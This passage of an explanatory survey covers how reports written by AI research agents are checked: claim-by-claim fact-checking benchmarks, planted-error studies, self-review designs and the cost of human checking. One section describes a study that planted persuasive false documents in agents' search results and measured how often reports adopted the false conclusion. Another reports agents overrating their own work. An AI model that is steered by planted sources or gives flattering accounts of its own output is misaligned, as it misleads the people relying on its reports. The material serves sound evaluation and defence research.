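Finding an error that every draft shares requires evidence from outside the report. Claim-by-claim checking splits the report into claims and compares each with outside sources.

### From sentence to verdict

Checking systems differ in their details, but most follow roughly the same procedure.

1. Extract the claims. "Sales grew by 8% a year because offices reopened" makes one claim about growth and another about its cause.
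2. Restore their context. "They grew by 8% a year" means nothing until someone fills in which sales, which country and which years.
3. Decide which claims are checkable.
4. Find evidence for or against each one.
5. Give a verdict.
6. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole report.

*NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for news written by AI, requires each extracted claim to make sense on its own, be specific enough to check, contain a single assertion and keep the meaning of the original text. The last two requirements can conflict. Splitting the example into "sales grew" and "offices reopened" gives two simple claims but loses the claim about cause.

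*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping each sentence whole and giving the checker the entire report as context. If a source contradicts any part of a sentence, the whole sentence counts as contradicted. Otherwise, if any part remains unsettled, the sentence counts as inconclusive.

The third step can remove some of the most important content. Huang and colleagues treat headings, research questions, opinions, speculation and statements about the future as uncheckable. That standard would exclude the 29 forecasts in the coffee-machine firm's market-entry report, and probably the recommendation too.

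*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) illustrates its four verdicts with claims from a memo that was checked against a company's official filings. The memo's operating income figure of $4.5 billion, up 8.5%, matched the filing exactly and counted as verified. Its number of customer transactions differed from the filing, but the mismatch was too ambiguous to refute the claim, so the claim counted as partially verified. The average amount per purchase was unverified because the sources contained no such figure. The claim that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth was refuted because the filing included that figure.

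An unverified claim may still be true, because the evidence may be in sources the checker did not use. Some methods for combining verdicts count unverified claims as errors, while others keep them separate.

The simplest combined score is the share of claims that pass, but it gives a minor detail the same weight as the demand estimate. Huang and colleagues rate claims from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (the main conclusion fails without it). They used these ratings to direct experts to the important claims. A client with time to check only 30 claims could use such ratings to choose which ones.

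### Support from a source and truth

A claim has citation support if it matches the content of the cited source. A claim with citation support can still be false, and the page cited for a true claim may not support it.

Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, tested only citation support. A model judge compared each claim with each source it cited and decided whether the source supported it fully, partly or not at all. Across 100 reports from each of four commercial research agents, the share with full support ranged from 55% for Google's Gemini to 71% for OpenAI's agent.

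A checker has to look beyond a report's own sources to test whether its statements are true. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that extracts statements about numbers, events, dates, places and people, whether or not they have a citation. The agent searches the web for evidence and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. In 900 reports that nine commercial systems wrote in 2025, the share of statements labeled right ranged from 59% for Perplexity to 82% for Manus.

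Unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones in all nine systems. The average report from OpenAI's agent contained 46 checkable statements, of which 35 were right, 3 wrong and 8 unknown. Unknown statements can include both inventions and true facts that are hard to find, which a client would want to treat very differently.

Gemini's agent got 77% of its statements right in this test, although sources fully supported only 55% of its claims in the earlier one. The two studies used different questions and methods, so their results are only loosely comparable, but they are consistent with the idea that a claim can be true even if its sources don't fully support it.

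The checker's labels are uncertain too. Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the checker agreed with them on 73%. A person using GPT-5.2 re-examined 20 of the disagreements and found the checker right in 70% of them, but GPT-5.2 is made by the same company as the checker's own model, GPT-5-mini.

### Tracing claims without a citation

Writers rarely repeat a citation after every sentence, so checking only the cited sentences misses much of a report. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into six types.

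- Type A has its own citation, such as the claim that certain cells exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories.
- Type B relies on a source cited in the same paragraph. The next sentence attributes the gain to layers of different materials and depends on the same source.
- Type C relies on a source from an earlier paragraph, such as a later claim that higher efficiency will reduce the land needed for solar farms.
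- Types D and E cover statements about the report itself and others that outside evidence cannot check.
- Type F has no source that anyone can trace, such as the claim that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane.

For types B and C, a model identifies the earlier sentences that a claim depends on. The checker then reads the sources those sentences cite, and counts a source as support only after confirming that it backs the claim. A mistaken link to an earlier sentence is therefore more likely to cause a false alarm than to let an unsupported claim through.

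Claims can be lost before the checker reads any source. In the configuration that Han and colleagues chose for large-scale use, the extraction step found 91% of the claims that human annotators identified. At that rate, nearly 30 of 300 claims would never reach the checker. Errors in sorting claims into types could exclude more.

DEER's full evaluation, which also includes a rubric, costs about $0.50 to $1 per report. It is this cheap partly because it reads only the sources a report cites. It does not search for evidence on the hurricane claim, but a separate measure records how many of the claims that need evidence have any.

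### How specialists did on planted errors

Huang and colleagues wanted to test checkers against correct verdicts, so they first examined whether specialists could supply them. They recruited doctoral students with publications in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in their own field, and research agents answered them with reports. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about and judged around 40 claims in each. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five specialists.

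The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in the test set. They planted errors in 120 of these and confirmed that the other 23 were correct. The planted errors imitated mistakes that research agents had made in a pilot study. One swapped the findings of two papers, and another changed the frequency of a resistance gene from one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. A third presented one of several factors behind language learners' listening scores as the main one.

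The specialists judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly, even though they knew the task contained hidden tests and their full pay depended on passing them. This figure is weak evidence of their accuracy on ordinary reports, because the known-answer claims were deliberately weighted toward unsupported ones. These made up 84% of the total, so a person who rejected every claim would have scored 84%.

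The specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, in reports on their own subjects. Their score corresponds to 87 correct judgements out of 143. If they judged all 23 sound claims correctly, they caught 64 errors, and if they misjudged all 23, they caught 87.

### Settling disputes instead of starting from nothing

The same specialists did much better with help from an agent. After the unaided round, they did three audits, each with a stronger agent. Where the agent's verdict differed from the current one, the specialist compared the evidence for both and decided which to keep. Accuracy on the known-answer claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The specialists were told that each agent could be wrong, but they did not know how good it was.

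In the first audit, the agent alone was right on 73% of the known-answer claims. The specialists and the agent together were right on 80%, which was better than either achieved alone. The specialists accepted a correct objection on 22% of claims and rejected a mistaken one on 13%. The agent misled them on 3%. On another 11%, both were wrong, and the error remained because an audit of disagreements can't find errors that both sides share.

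The three audits together took about a third of the specialists' total time. Confirming or rejecting a specific objection seems to be much easier than finding an error unprompted, as some have argued. However, the specialists returned to the same claims in every round, so part of the improvement may come from rechecking them.

Planted errors are useful because the researchers know the right answer. Measuring only how often specialists agreed would not have revealed errors that they all missed. But the method tests only the kinds of error that the researchers thought of, and it cannot test for omissions. The sound claims also had explicit citations and a narrow scope, so 90.9% is probably too high for claims that combine many sources.

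Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 15 reports to see whether a few of them had produced the result. The gain in the last audit was 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9, so it probably did not come from one or two unusual reports. The small number of specialists is a separate limitation, because resampling the reports cannot show how other people would perform, such as an industry analyst checking market data instead of academic papers.

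Among the claims without planted errors, 27% were unsupported. The rate for complete reports could be much lower, because the researchers selected important claims and ones that an automatic checker had flagged as suspicious.

### An agent built to check

The best-known earlier checkers, SAFE and VeriScore, suit simple facts that one sentence on a web page can settle. SAFE breaks an answer into small facts, runs several Google searches and judges each fact from the short extracts in the search results. VeriScore works similarly but checks only verifiable claims, in a single pass. A claim in a research report may depend on details spread across a whole paper, and search extracts often leave those details out.

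Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads more of each source.

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the claim means.
2. It writes several different search queries.
3. It retrieves documents and has a model summarise them.
4. It asks each document further questions about details that the summary may have left out.
5. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise, it gives a verdict with reasons.

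The researchers compared it with earlier checkers and with GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that they adapted for checking. For this comparison, they counted both inconclusive and contradicted claims as unsupported. All systems ran on GPT-4.1 unless the table names another model. The share of unsupported claims caught is approximate, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

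| Checker | Accuracy | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Unsupported claims caught | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | 77% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | 80% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | 56% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | 75% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | 80% | Not reported |

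DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 27.5 points higher than SAFE's and 14.3 points higher than GPT-Researcher's. SAFE caught about as many unsupported claims as DeepFact-Eval, but only because it rejected most claims, supported or not. About 60% of the test claims were sound, so a checker that approved everything would have been more accurate than SAFE. GPT-Researcher was too lenient and accepted documents on the right topic as evidence even when they did not support the specific claim.

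The comparison somewhat favours DeepFact-Eval, because its objections had helped revise the verdicts used as the standard. The planted errors avoid this problem because their answers were fixed in advance. Huang and colleagues report that no rival did better than DeepFact-Eval on the claims with known answers.

At $1.16 per claim, checking a 300-claim report would cost about $350. Checking related claims in batches of ten would reduce this to about $63, but the checker would miss far more unsupported claims. DEER's check costs at most about a dollar per report because it tests only whether the cited sources support the claims.

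### When the source is wrong

Citation checks do not catch a false source that the report quotes accurately. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such sources lead research agents to false conclusions. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that argued for it. They added these documents to their test systems' search results without publishing anything on the open web, and counted the reports that adopted the false conclusion.

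The main experiments used two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. No report reached the chosen conclusion without a false document, but 54.7% did on average when there was one. Adding more made little difference, and the average peaked at 61% with three. Documents that looked like research papers were more persuasive than those that looked like social media posts (61% against 37.5%).

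Timing mattered even more. False documents misled the agent in 40.5% of reports when they appeared before the research began and in 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote up its findings. An agent that reads a false source early may still find evidence against it, but one that reads it at the final stage has little chance to.

Five models with web search had all identified every one of these documents as false when asked about it directly, because the researchers revised or discarded any document that one of the five accepted. Three of these models also powered the research agents, so the agents adopted conclusions that their own models could have recognised as false if the agents had checked the sources while working.

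In tests with DeerFlow, checking each claim after the report was finished cut the share of reports with the false conclusion from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The checking agent searched the same collection as the original agent, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

These rates cover only cases where an agent has already encountered a persuasive false document, so they don't show how often agents encounter one on the real web, where false documents may also be less carefully written. But a business report can easily depend on one source for a crucial figure, and a second page that copies the figure from that source adds no independent evidence.

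### What small error rates add up to

If every claim in the 300-claim report is checkable and has a 98% chance of being right, the report will contain 6 wrong claims on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.2%. Each claim would need about a 99.8% chance of being right for the report to have an even chance of being error-free.

Even 98% may be too high, because 4% to 15% of statements were wrong in Wang and colleagues' tests, depending on the system and not counting the unknown ones. Those systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

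The 0.2% figure assumes that errors are independent. If they come in groups of three because one bad source affects three claims, the average is still 6 errors per report, but the chance of an error-free report rises to 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰), and the reports that do contain errors contain more of them on average.

Now suppose a checker catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound claims.

| | Wrong claims | Sound claims | Total |
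|---|---|---|---|
| In the report | 6 | 294 | 300 |
| Flagged | 4.2 | 14.7 | 18.9 |
| Not flagged | 1.8 | 279.3 | 281.1 |

The checker flags about 19 claims, of which 4 are real errors, and misses about 2 others. A reviewer has to examine 19 claims instead of 300, but nearly four flags in five are false alarms, so the reviewer may start to dismiss flags too quickly. Even if the reviewer handles every flag correctly, the chance that the report is free of errors rises only to about 16%.

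At its measured rates, DeepFact-Eval would create more work. With GPT-4.1, it would flag about 39 claims in this report, of which 4 or 5 would be real errors. With GPT-5, it would flag about 29, of which 5 would be real errors. These estimates are rough because the benchmark counts inconclusive claims as unsupported and many of its errors were planted.

Most flags are false because most claims are sound. If the report were only 80% accurate, the checker, which catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, would raise 54 flags, 42 of them correct. As agents become more accurate, a larger share of the same checker's flags are false, so reducing false alarms becomes more important.

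### Writing a report so that others can check it

Much of the work in these procedures is recovering material the research agent already had, such as the passage a figure came from. The agent can include this material with the report.

For quoted facts, the report can include the exact passage and a saved copy of the source. A program can then confirm that the passage appears in the source, which catches invented quotations without relying on a model. A person or a model still has to judge whether the passage, read in context, supports the claim.

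A report can include its calculations as code that anyone can run, along with the data. This meets one of DEER's criteria, that a third party should be able to reproduce the numbers. It also lets the client change an assumption. The coffee-machine firm could replace 40,000 machines with 25,000 and immediately see how its sales forecast changes.

An evidence log records what each claim rests on. The instructions that Wu and colleagues gave their checking model are a good basis for its format. The model had to give separate verdicts on whether the citation supported the claim and whether the claim was true, list the passages behind each verdict, and state how the result affected the client's question. It was not allowed to treat a page that failed to load as evidence against a claim, or to rely on its memory when evidence was missing. An entry in the firm's log might look like this.

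| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Offices bought 40,000 new machines last year |
| Passage | The trade association counts 40,000 machines, "new and reconditioned" |
| Does the source support it? | Partly, because the figure includes second-hand machines |
| Is it true? | No, because customs records show 25,000 new machines |
| What depends on it | The demand estimate, the sales forecast and the recommendation |

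A reviewer can use the last field to decide which claims to check first. An agent that fills in the log can make mistakes there too, so its verdicts are less valuable than the passages and code, which someone else can use to reach a different verdict.

### Selection, weighting and the recommendation

Claim checking does not test how the agent selected its facts. A report could list ten accurate reasons to enter a market and leave out five equally accurate reasons to stay away, and every claim would pass. A reviewer could notice such omissions more easily if the evidence log also listed the sources the agent rejected.

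Checking each claim separately also doesn't show whether the report weighs them correctly. Sources may support the claims that buyers care about fast repairs and that they care about low prices. But whether a distributor with quick repairs is worth a 10% higher price depends on how much each matters to buyers, which the two claims don't establish. The recommendation also depends on how much risk the firm is willing to take.

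Han and colleagues therefore assess reasoning and coverage separately, using a model judge with a rubric and expert guidance. In their tests, scores for claim accuracy and analysis sometimes moved in opposite directions. When Claude Opus 4.5 could search the web, its score for the accuracy and sourcing of information rose from 2.3 to 6.9 out of 10, but its analysis score fell from 5.7 to 5.1. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with a smaller fall in its analysis score. They suggest that a lot of outside information can make the problem less clearly defined and the argument less clearly structured.

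## Agents that review and revise their own work

Most of the checks described so far start after a report is finished, when correcting one error can mean redoing much of the work. Many agents also check their own work before delivering it, which is called self-verification. The agent, or a second model in the same system, looks for faults in a draft, and the agent then revises it.

What a review can find depends largely on the information it adds. Four designs are common, and many systems combine them.

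| Design | What the review adds | What it could find in the market-entry report | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model rereads its draft | A second look at the same text | Two different sales figures for the same year | A wrong figure that the draft uses consistently |
| The model rereads the draft with tools | Source pages, new searches and the output of code | A source that counts second-hand machines along with new ones | An error that no other available source contradicts |
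| A separate model reviews the draft, or the same model does so without seeing the earlier work | A reader who has not followed the author's reasoning | A recommendation that doesn't follow from the evidence | Whatever author and reviewer both get wrong |
| Several runs work on the same question and the system compares them | Differences between the runs | A rival's factory that only one run came across | A mistake that every run makes |

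### Rereading without new evidence

In 2023, several research groups reported that models could improve their answers just by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on questions with known answers. A model answered each question, wrote a review of its answer, and then used the review to answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. Weaker models did worse. Llama-2 fell from 62% to 36.5% on the same kind of problem.

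The earlier gains had mostly depended on an answer key. Researchers had used the key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With the key, two rounds of review raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, the score fell to 74.7%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three times in four. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than the reverse.

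Some other gains from reviewing came from poor original instructions. In one experiment on writing text under set constraints, the review prompt explained the task better than the original prompt, and reviewing raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any review, and reviewing lowered this to 75.1. A client with a list of requirements should therefore give it to the agent at the start instead of saving it for the review.

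All these models are now old, and later work is more encouraging about models' ability to correct errors as they reason. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into the reasoning of open models and let them continue. Across a range of models and datasets, the models often corrected the errors, sometimes pointing them out and sometimes just continuing with the right value. Even models without special training in long reasoning did this.

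The two findings are compatible because Silver and colleagues tested whether a model can recover while it is still working, whereas in the 2023 experiments models reconsidered a finished answer. An inserted error may also be easier to notice than a model's own, because the model would not necessarily make it. That would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that models gain least from checking themselves.

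### Turning a review into narrow questions

*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepVerifier, a system that supplies a research agent's review with outside evidence and a list of places to look for errors. To draw up the list, the researchers first had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 90 questions that required evidence from several websites. The runs averaged 33 steps and 8.2 million tokens.

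Two annotators compared each failed run with a person's solution and noted where the agent had gone wrong. They found 555 errors. The reported ratio of right to wrong answers implies about 46 failed runs, for an average of about 12 errors each. On average, 63% of the errors that one annotator listed also appeared on the other's list, so even people with a worked solution overlooked or disagreed about many errors.

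They sorted the errors into five classes and 13 subclasses. The most common were problems with finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence or running overly general searches. Faulty reasoning came next, including drawing conclusions too early and misreading sources. The other classes were misunderstanding the question, failed actions such as a wrong click, and running out of steps.

DeepVerifier uses this taxonomy in a cycle of six steps.

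1. Summary: a model lists the sources that the agent visited at each step and the facts it took from them, without interpreting them. The full record of a run is too long for any model to read at once.
2. Likely errors: the model looks for suspicious behaviour in the summary and matches it to an error type from the taxonomy.
3. Questions: it writes at most three narrow questions that outside evidence can answer, such as whether a certain source really makes a certain claim.
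4. Evidence: another agent answers the questions using web search, screenshots and code.
5. Verdict: a judge model scores the original answer from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct). A score of 1 or 2 is a rejection.
6. Retry: the agent tries again with advice on what to avoid, and with the correct answer if the check has already turned it up.

An agent asked for a researcher's earliest publication might take it from an incomplete list on another site. Redoing the whole search might lead to the same list. Asking a narrow question, such as whether the researcher's own website names anything earlier, takes much less work and directly addresses the risk that the list is incomplete.

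Wan and colleagues tested the importance of each part by removing it. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of rejections that were justified and the share of wrong answers the system rejected. Their percentages fit a test of 90 answers, 42 of them wrong, so the counts can be worked out.

| Version | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
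| Full system | 30 | 10 | 73 |
| Without gathering evidence | 6 | 0 | 25 |
| Without breaking the check into questions | 20 | 3 | 62 |

When the judge had no evidence, it caught obvious failures, such as a program that had not run, but accepted 36 of the 42 wrong answers. This resembles the 2023 result, but with a newer model and a research task. When the checking agent could search the web but did not have the narrow questions, it tended to redo the whole task and make the same mistakes as the original agent.

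The case for gathering evidence is stronger than that for asking narrow questions. The questions led the system to catch 10 more wrong answers but also to reject 7 more right ones, so correct verdicts rose only from 65 to 68. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an accepted error does compared with an unnecessary retry.

The paper's summary gives accuracy gains of 8% to 11% on hard parts of two benchmarks, GAIA and XBench-DeepSearch, when capable commercial models run the agent. The detailed results are more mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on GAIA as a whole rose from about 52% to 59% after ten rounds of feedback, and accuracy on the tasks that needed web browsing rose by 11 percentage points. On XBench-DeepSearch, accuracy rose from 41% to a peak of 47%, then ended at 44%. With GPT-4.1, accuracy on GAIA rose by at most about 3 points.

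All of these benchmarks have short answers and an answer key. Wan and colleagues expect that breaking a check into questions will also work for reports, but they did not test this. Three questions may be enough to check one answer, but in a report of 300 claims they would help only if the system could identify the few claims that the recommendation depends on.

### From short answers to long reports

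*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026) reports results for MiroThinker-H1 on both kinds of task. This research agent adds two verifiers to an earlier one, MiroThinker-1.7. During the work, the local verifier prompts the agent to explore alternatives and test them with its tools before acting on its first choice. At the end, the global verifier organises the evidence behind each possible answer, sends the agent back for more if there is too little, and selects the answer with the most complete support.

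On BrowseComp, the set of hard-to-find facts, the two verifiers raised accuracy from 74.0% to 88.2%. On 295 questions that the earlier agent had often failed, the local verifier alone raised accuracy from 32.1% to 58.5% and cut the average number of steps from 1,185 to 211. The drop in steps suggests that the earlier agent had spent much of its effort on wrong leads.

On 50 long-report tasks graded with DeepResearchEval, MiroThinker's overall score rose only slightly, from 77.5 to 78.0 out of 100. Quality rose by 0.3 points and factual accuracy by 0.6. Lidong Bing worked on both DeepResearchEval and MiroThinker, but any bias in favour of MiroThinker would probably help both versions.

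One plausible explanation is that all the evidence for a BrowseComp question bears on a single answer, so a verifier can compare the candidates, whereas a report has hundreds of claims and no single answer to select. The grading method may also be too coarse to detect real improvements, and 50 tasks are too few to measure a small difference reliably.

TTD-DR, a Google system described in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), works from a draft, as many human writers do. The model first writes a rough report from what it already knows. It then uses the gaps in the draft to choose the next search, and revises the draft with what it finds. Each search can add details or check something already in the draft, and the cycle can repeat up to 20 times.

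TTD-DR also revises its intermediate products, such as the research plan and the answers to individual searches. It writes several versions of each. A model judge scores them for helpfulness and comprehensiveness and adds comments, and the system uses this feedback to revise the versions before merging them into one. The researchers first added this revision process to a basic agent, then added the evolving draft. Model judges graded the reports in both studies.

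| Change | Short answers on GAIA | Long reports |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker: add the two verifiers | 82.7% to 88.5% right | Score of 77.5 to 78.0 |
| TTD-DR: add scored revision of parts | 61.8% to 63.0% right | Preferred to OpenAI's agent in 39.4% to 60.9% of comparisons |
| TTD-DR: then add a draft revised through search | 63.0% to 69.1% right | Preferred in 60.9% to 69.1% of comparisons |

Scored revision raised the rate at which the judge preferred TTD-DR's reports by more than 20 points, but raised the system's accuracy on GAIA by only about one point. The judge compared the finished reports on helpfulness and comprehensiveness, which the revision had also aimed to improve, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to the judge's criteria. Accuracy was only one of four parts of helpfulness. However, the researchers chose the judge after comparing its verdicts with people's on 200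 reports, and a more comprehensive report may be better without being more accurate.

Revising the draft through search brought in outside evidence at every step and improved both measures. With a draft to work from, the agent asked search questions that covered more new ground, and by the ninth step it had already incorporated about half of the information in the final report. On DeepConsult, a set of business and consulting questions much like the coffee-machine firm's, the two additions together raised the preference rate from 24.5% to 74.5%.

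### Checks at every stage

A verifier can also control whether an agent moves on to the next stage. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes PTAH, which writes illustrated reports and applies checks at three stages.

- Planning: fixed rules check the plan's format and the use of tools. A model then judges whether the plan covers the question, whether its sections fit together and whether the planned images suit the argument.
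- Research: separate agents collect evidence for each section. The verifier checks whether sources support the claims, whether numbers and references are consistent, and whether anything in the plan is missing. It returns faulty work for revision or more research.
- Writing: the system revises each section, then the images, then the report as a whole, and finally the layout.

For the coffee-machine firm, a check on the plan could catch a badly defined market before the agent had collected any figures for it.

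The verifier in PTAH helped the system finish tasks and cite sources accurately. On 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, 87.5% of PTAH's citations supported the claims they accompanied, compared with 30.3% when the researchers removed the verifier. The lower figure covers only the 68 runs that finished, because 14 failed during planning and 18 during research.

Some of the improvement came from extra searches that the checks prompted. The complete system made about 13 searches per report, compared with about 5 for the version without a verifier. A rejection is meant to send the agent to look for better evidence, but this comparison doesn't show how well the agent would have done if it had searched more from the start.

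A model judge scored PTAH barely higher overall than WebThinker, a text-only system running on the same base model (45.16 against 45.00). PTAH scored higher for insight and lower for comprehensiveness. The final round of revision improved PTAH's overall score, which was 42.13 without it. People compared reports on 25 tasks and favoured PTAH, but they assessed the images and presentation, not whether the claims were true.

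PTAH's verifier ran on the same model as its planner and researchers, yet its checks worked much better than unaided rereading. The obvious difference is that the verifier could compare claims with sources and apply fixed rules. For example, other systems in the test often invented web addresses, and a program can detect many of these by trying to open them, without needing a more capable model than the one that wrote the text.

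### Separating the author from the reviewer

When Anthropic's engineers had Claude build web applications over long runs, they used a separate agent to evaluate the work, because agents often overrated their own, particularly on subjective tasks such as visual design (InfoQ, 2026). The engineers calibrated the evaluator with example gradings. It scored each version for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. It also used the live pages as a visitor would and wrote a detailed critique for the next version.

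Anthropic reports that separating the roles did not remove the bias by itself, because the evaluator was still inclined to be generous to work by a language model. But its engineers found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the author critical of its own work. The sceptical evaluator then gave the author specific objections to respond to.

This is an account of engineering experience, not a controlled experiment. The evaluator had a separate role, explicit criteria and access to the running application, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. An application also offers more to test than a report does, because the evaluator can press a button and see what happens.

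Independent checks are still rare in automated research. Ding and colleagues examined nine closed-loop systems, in which each round's results feed into the next. Seven mechanically repeated their procedure, and another had a check that only its developers vouched for. The only system with an externally validated check predates language-model agents. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when acting as its own evaluator.

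### Shared blind spots

A separate reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent it reviews. If an agent gets 10% of its claims wrong and the reviewer has a 20% chance of missing each error, about 2% of all claims will be wrong and go unnoticed.

Now suppose that half of the agent's errors lie in a blind spot that the reviewer shares. The reviewer misses all of these, which make up 5% of claims, and 20% of the rest, which adds 1%. The share of claims with an unnoticed error is therefore 6%, three times as high. In general, if *e* is the author's error rate, *c* the share of errors in the common blind spot and *m* the share of other errors that a reviewer misses, the rate after *n* reviewers is

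*e* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ).

This assumes that all the reviewers share the same blind spot and otherwise make independent mistakes.

| Number of reviewers | Unnoticed errors, no shared blind spot | Unnoticed errors, half in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |

Each extra reviewer removes most of the remaining errors unless the reviewers share a blind spot, in which case the error rate can't fall below 5% no matter how many the developer adds. The overlap among Iyengar's model judges suggests that large shared blind spots are realistic.

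Debate between copies of a model is a poor remedy. In the 2023 experiments, three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's answers over two rounds answered 83.0% of the school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. The debate used nine responses in all, and a simple majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%. Huang, Chen and colleagues concluded that the debate had worked as a kind of vote, but less well than a simple majority vote.

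Voting across separate runs also has a limit, because an error in one run of a research agent tends to recur in others, as Wan and colleagues point out. If every run starts from the same popular web page about the coffee-machine market, the vote mostly reflects how prominent that page is.

People may be more independent reviewers of an agent's work than other models are. In the first DeepFact audit, specialists misjudged about 39% of the test claims before they got help, and the agent misjudged 27%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 11% of the claims (0.39 × 0.27), which matches the audit's result. With so few specialists, the match could be partly luck. But a model that shared half of the agent's errors would have been a worse second opinion.

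New evidence can reveal an error that an agent and its reviewer would otherwise both miss, even when they run on the same model. For example, two copies of a model may both accept a claim that offices bought 40,000 new coffee machines. If one of them has to look up the customs records, it may find a figure of 25,000, which conflicts with the claim.

### When to stop revising

Each review can make the work worse as well as better, so developers need a rule for when to stop. DeepVerifier stops when its judge accepts an answer or the agent reaches a set number of retries. TTD-DR stops after at most 20 rounds. MiroThinker-H1 works within a computing budget and then selects the best-supported answer.

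When an agent revises its answer until a judge accepts it, any wrong answer the judge accepts becomes final, and any right answer it rejects may be replaced by a wrong one. In the DeepVerifier experiments, the agent fixed many wrong answers in the early rounds but few in later ones. It changed a smaller number of right answers to wrong ones, but kept doing so round after round. Accuracy on GAIA therefore peaked at about the fourth round and then fell slightly.

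Finding that peak requires an answer key, so results after a number of rounds set in advance better reflect what a user would get. Developers can use practice questions to choose the number, but the best number for one kind of task may be too high or too low for another.

Retries also become riskier as agents improve. If 52 of an agent's 100 answers are right, a check with DeepVerifier's error rates would reject about 11 right answers and 34 wrong ones. Retrying helps as long as the agent gets more than 11 of those 45 right, about a quarter. If 90 of the 100 answers are right, the same check would reject about 19 right answers and 7 wrong ones. The agent would then need to get 19 of those 26 right, nearly three quarters, to keep its total at 90.

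The danger is greater still when an agent rewrites a long text. Suppose that 6 of 300 claims are wrong and a revision fixes 70% of them, or about 4.2 on average. If it also damages 1.5% of the 294 sound claims, it adds about 4.4 new errors and leaves the report slightly worse. The new errors can be hard to see, such as a dropped "up to" or a figure assigned to the wrong year. A model judge may not detect them, since the best method in CompareDR recognised fewer than half of the reports that people had confirmed were worse.

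Programmers rerun their old tests after every change to catch newly introduced errors, and a report-writing agent can do something similar. It can change only the passages the reviewer objected to, keep the previous version, and repeat the citation checks and calculations for whatever it changed. It can also refuse to alter a claim unless the reviewer supplies evidence against it. These rules protect facts and figures better than they protect the argument, because a change to one paragraph can undermine a later conclusion without making any single claim false.

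Revision also takes computing that the agent could use in other ways. Each round in the 2023 experiments needed two more model calls, one to review and one to answer again. Increasing MiroThinker-H1's computing from 16 to 64 times a baseline amount raised its BrowseComp score from 85.9% to 88.2%. DeepVerifier limits its use of computing by asking at most three questions and stopping once it accepts an answer. A fair test would still compare it with an agent that used the same amount of computing for extra attempts and a vote, because that kind of comparison reversed the apparent advantage of debate.

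A review step that is useful with one model may not be worth keeping with the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of how much text it could handle, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared its working text. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to argue that developers should keep questioning such additions, since the weaknesses they compensate for can disappear as models improve. Developers who use a reviewing agent should therefore measure again, with each new model, how many errors it catches and how much sound work it sends back.

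## What human checking costs

Even after an agent has reviewed its own report, a person has to decide whether to rely on it. Suppose the coffee-machine firm's analyst would need 40 hours to write the market-entry report herself. Getting a draft from an agent would take her only one hour, but checking all 300 claims at ten minutes each would take another 50. She would spend 11 hours more than if she had written the report herself.

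### Where checking breaks even

The analyst breaks even if she checks each claim in 7.8 minutes or leaves 66 of the 300 unchecked. Checking a random fifth of them takes 10 hours and saves 29 hours, but on average leaves four fifths of the errors in the report. The table assumes that six of the 300 claims are wrong and that she recognises every error she looks at.

| What the analyst checks | Claims checked | Total hours | Hours saved | Wrong claims left, on average |
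|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 39 | 6 |
| A random fifth | 60 | 11 | 29 | 4.8 |
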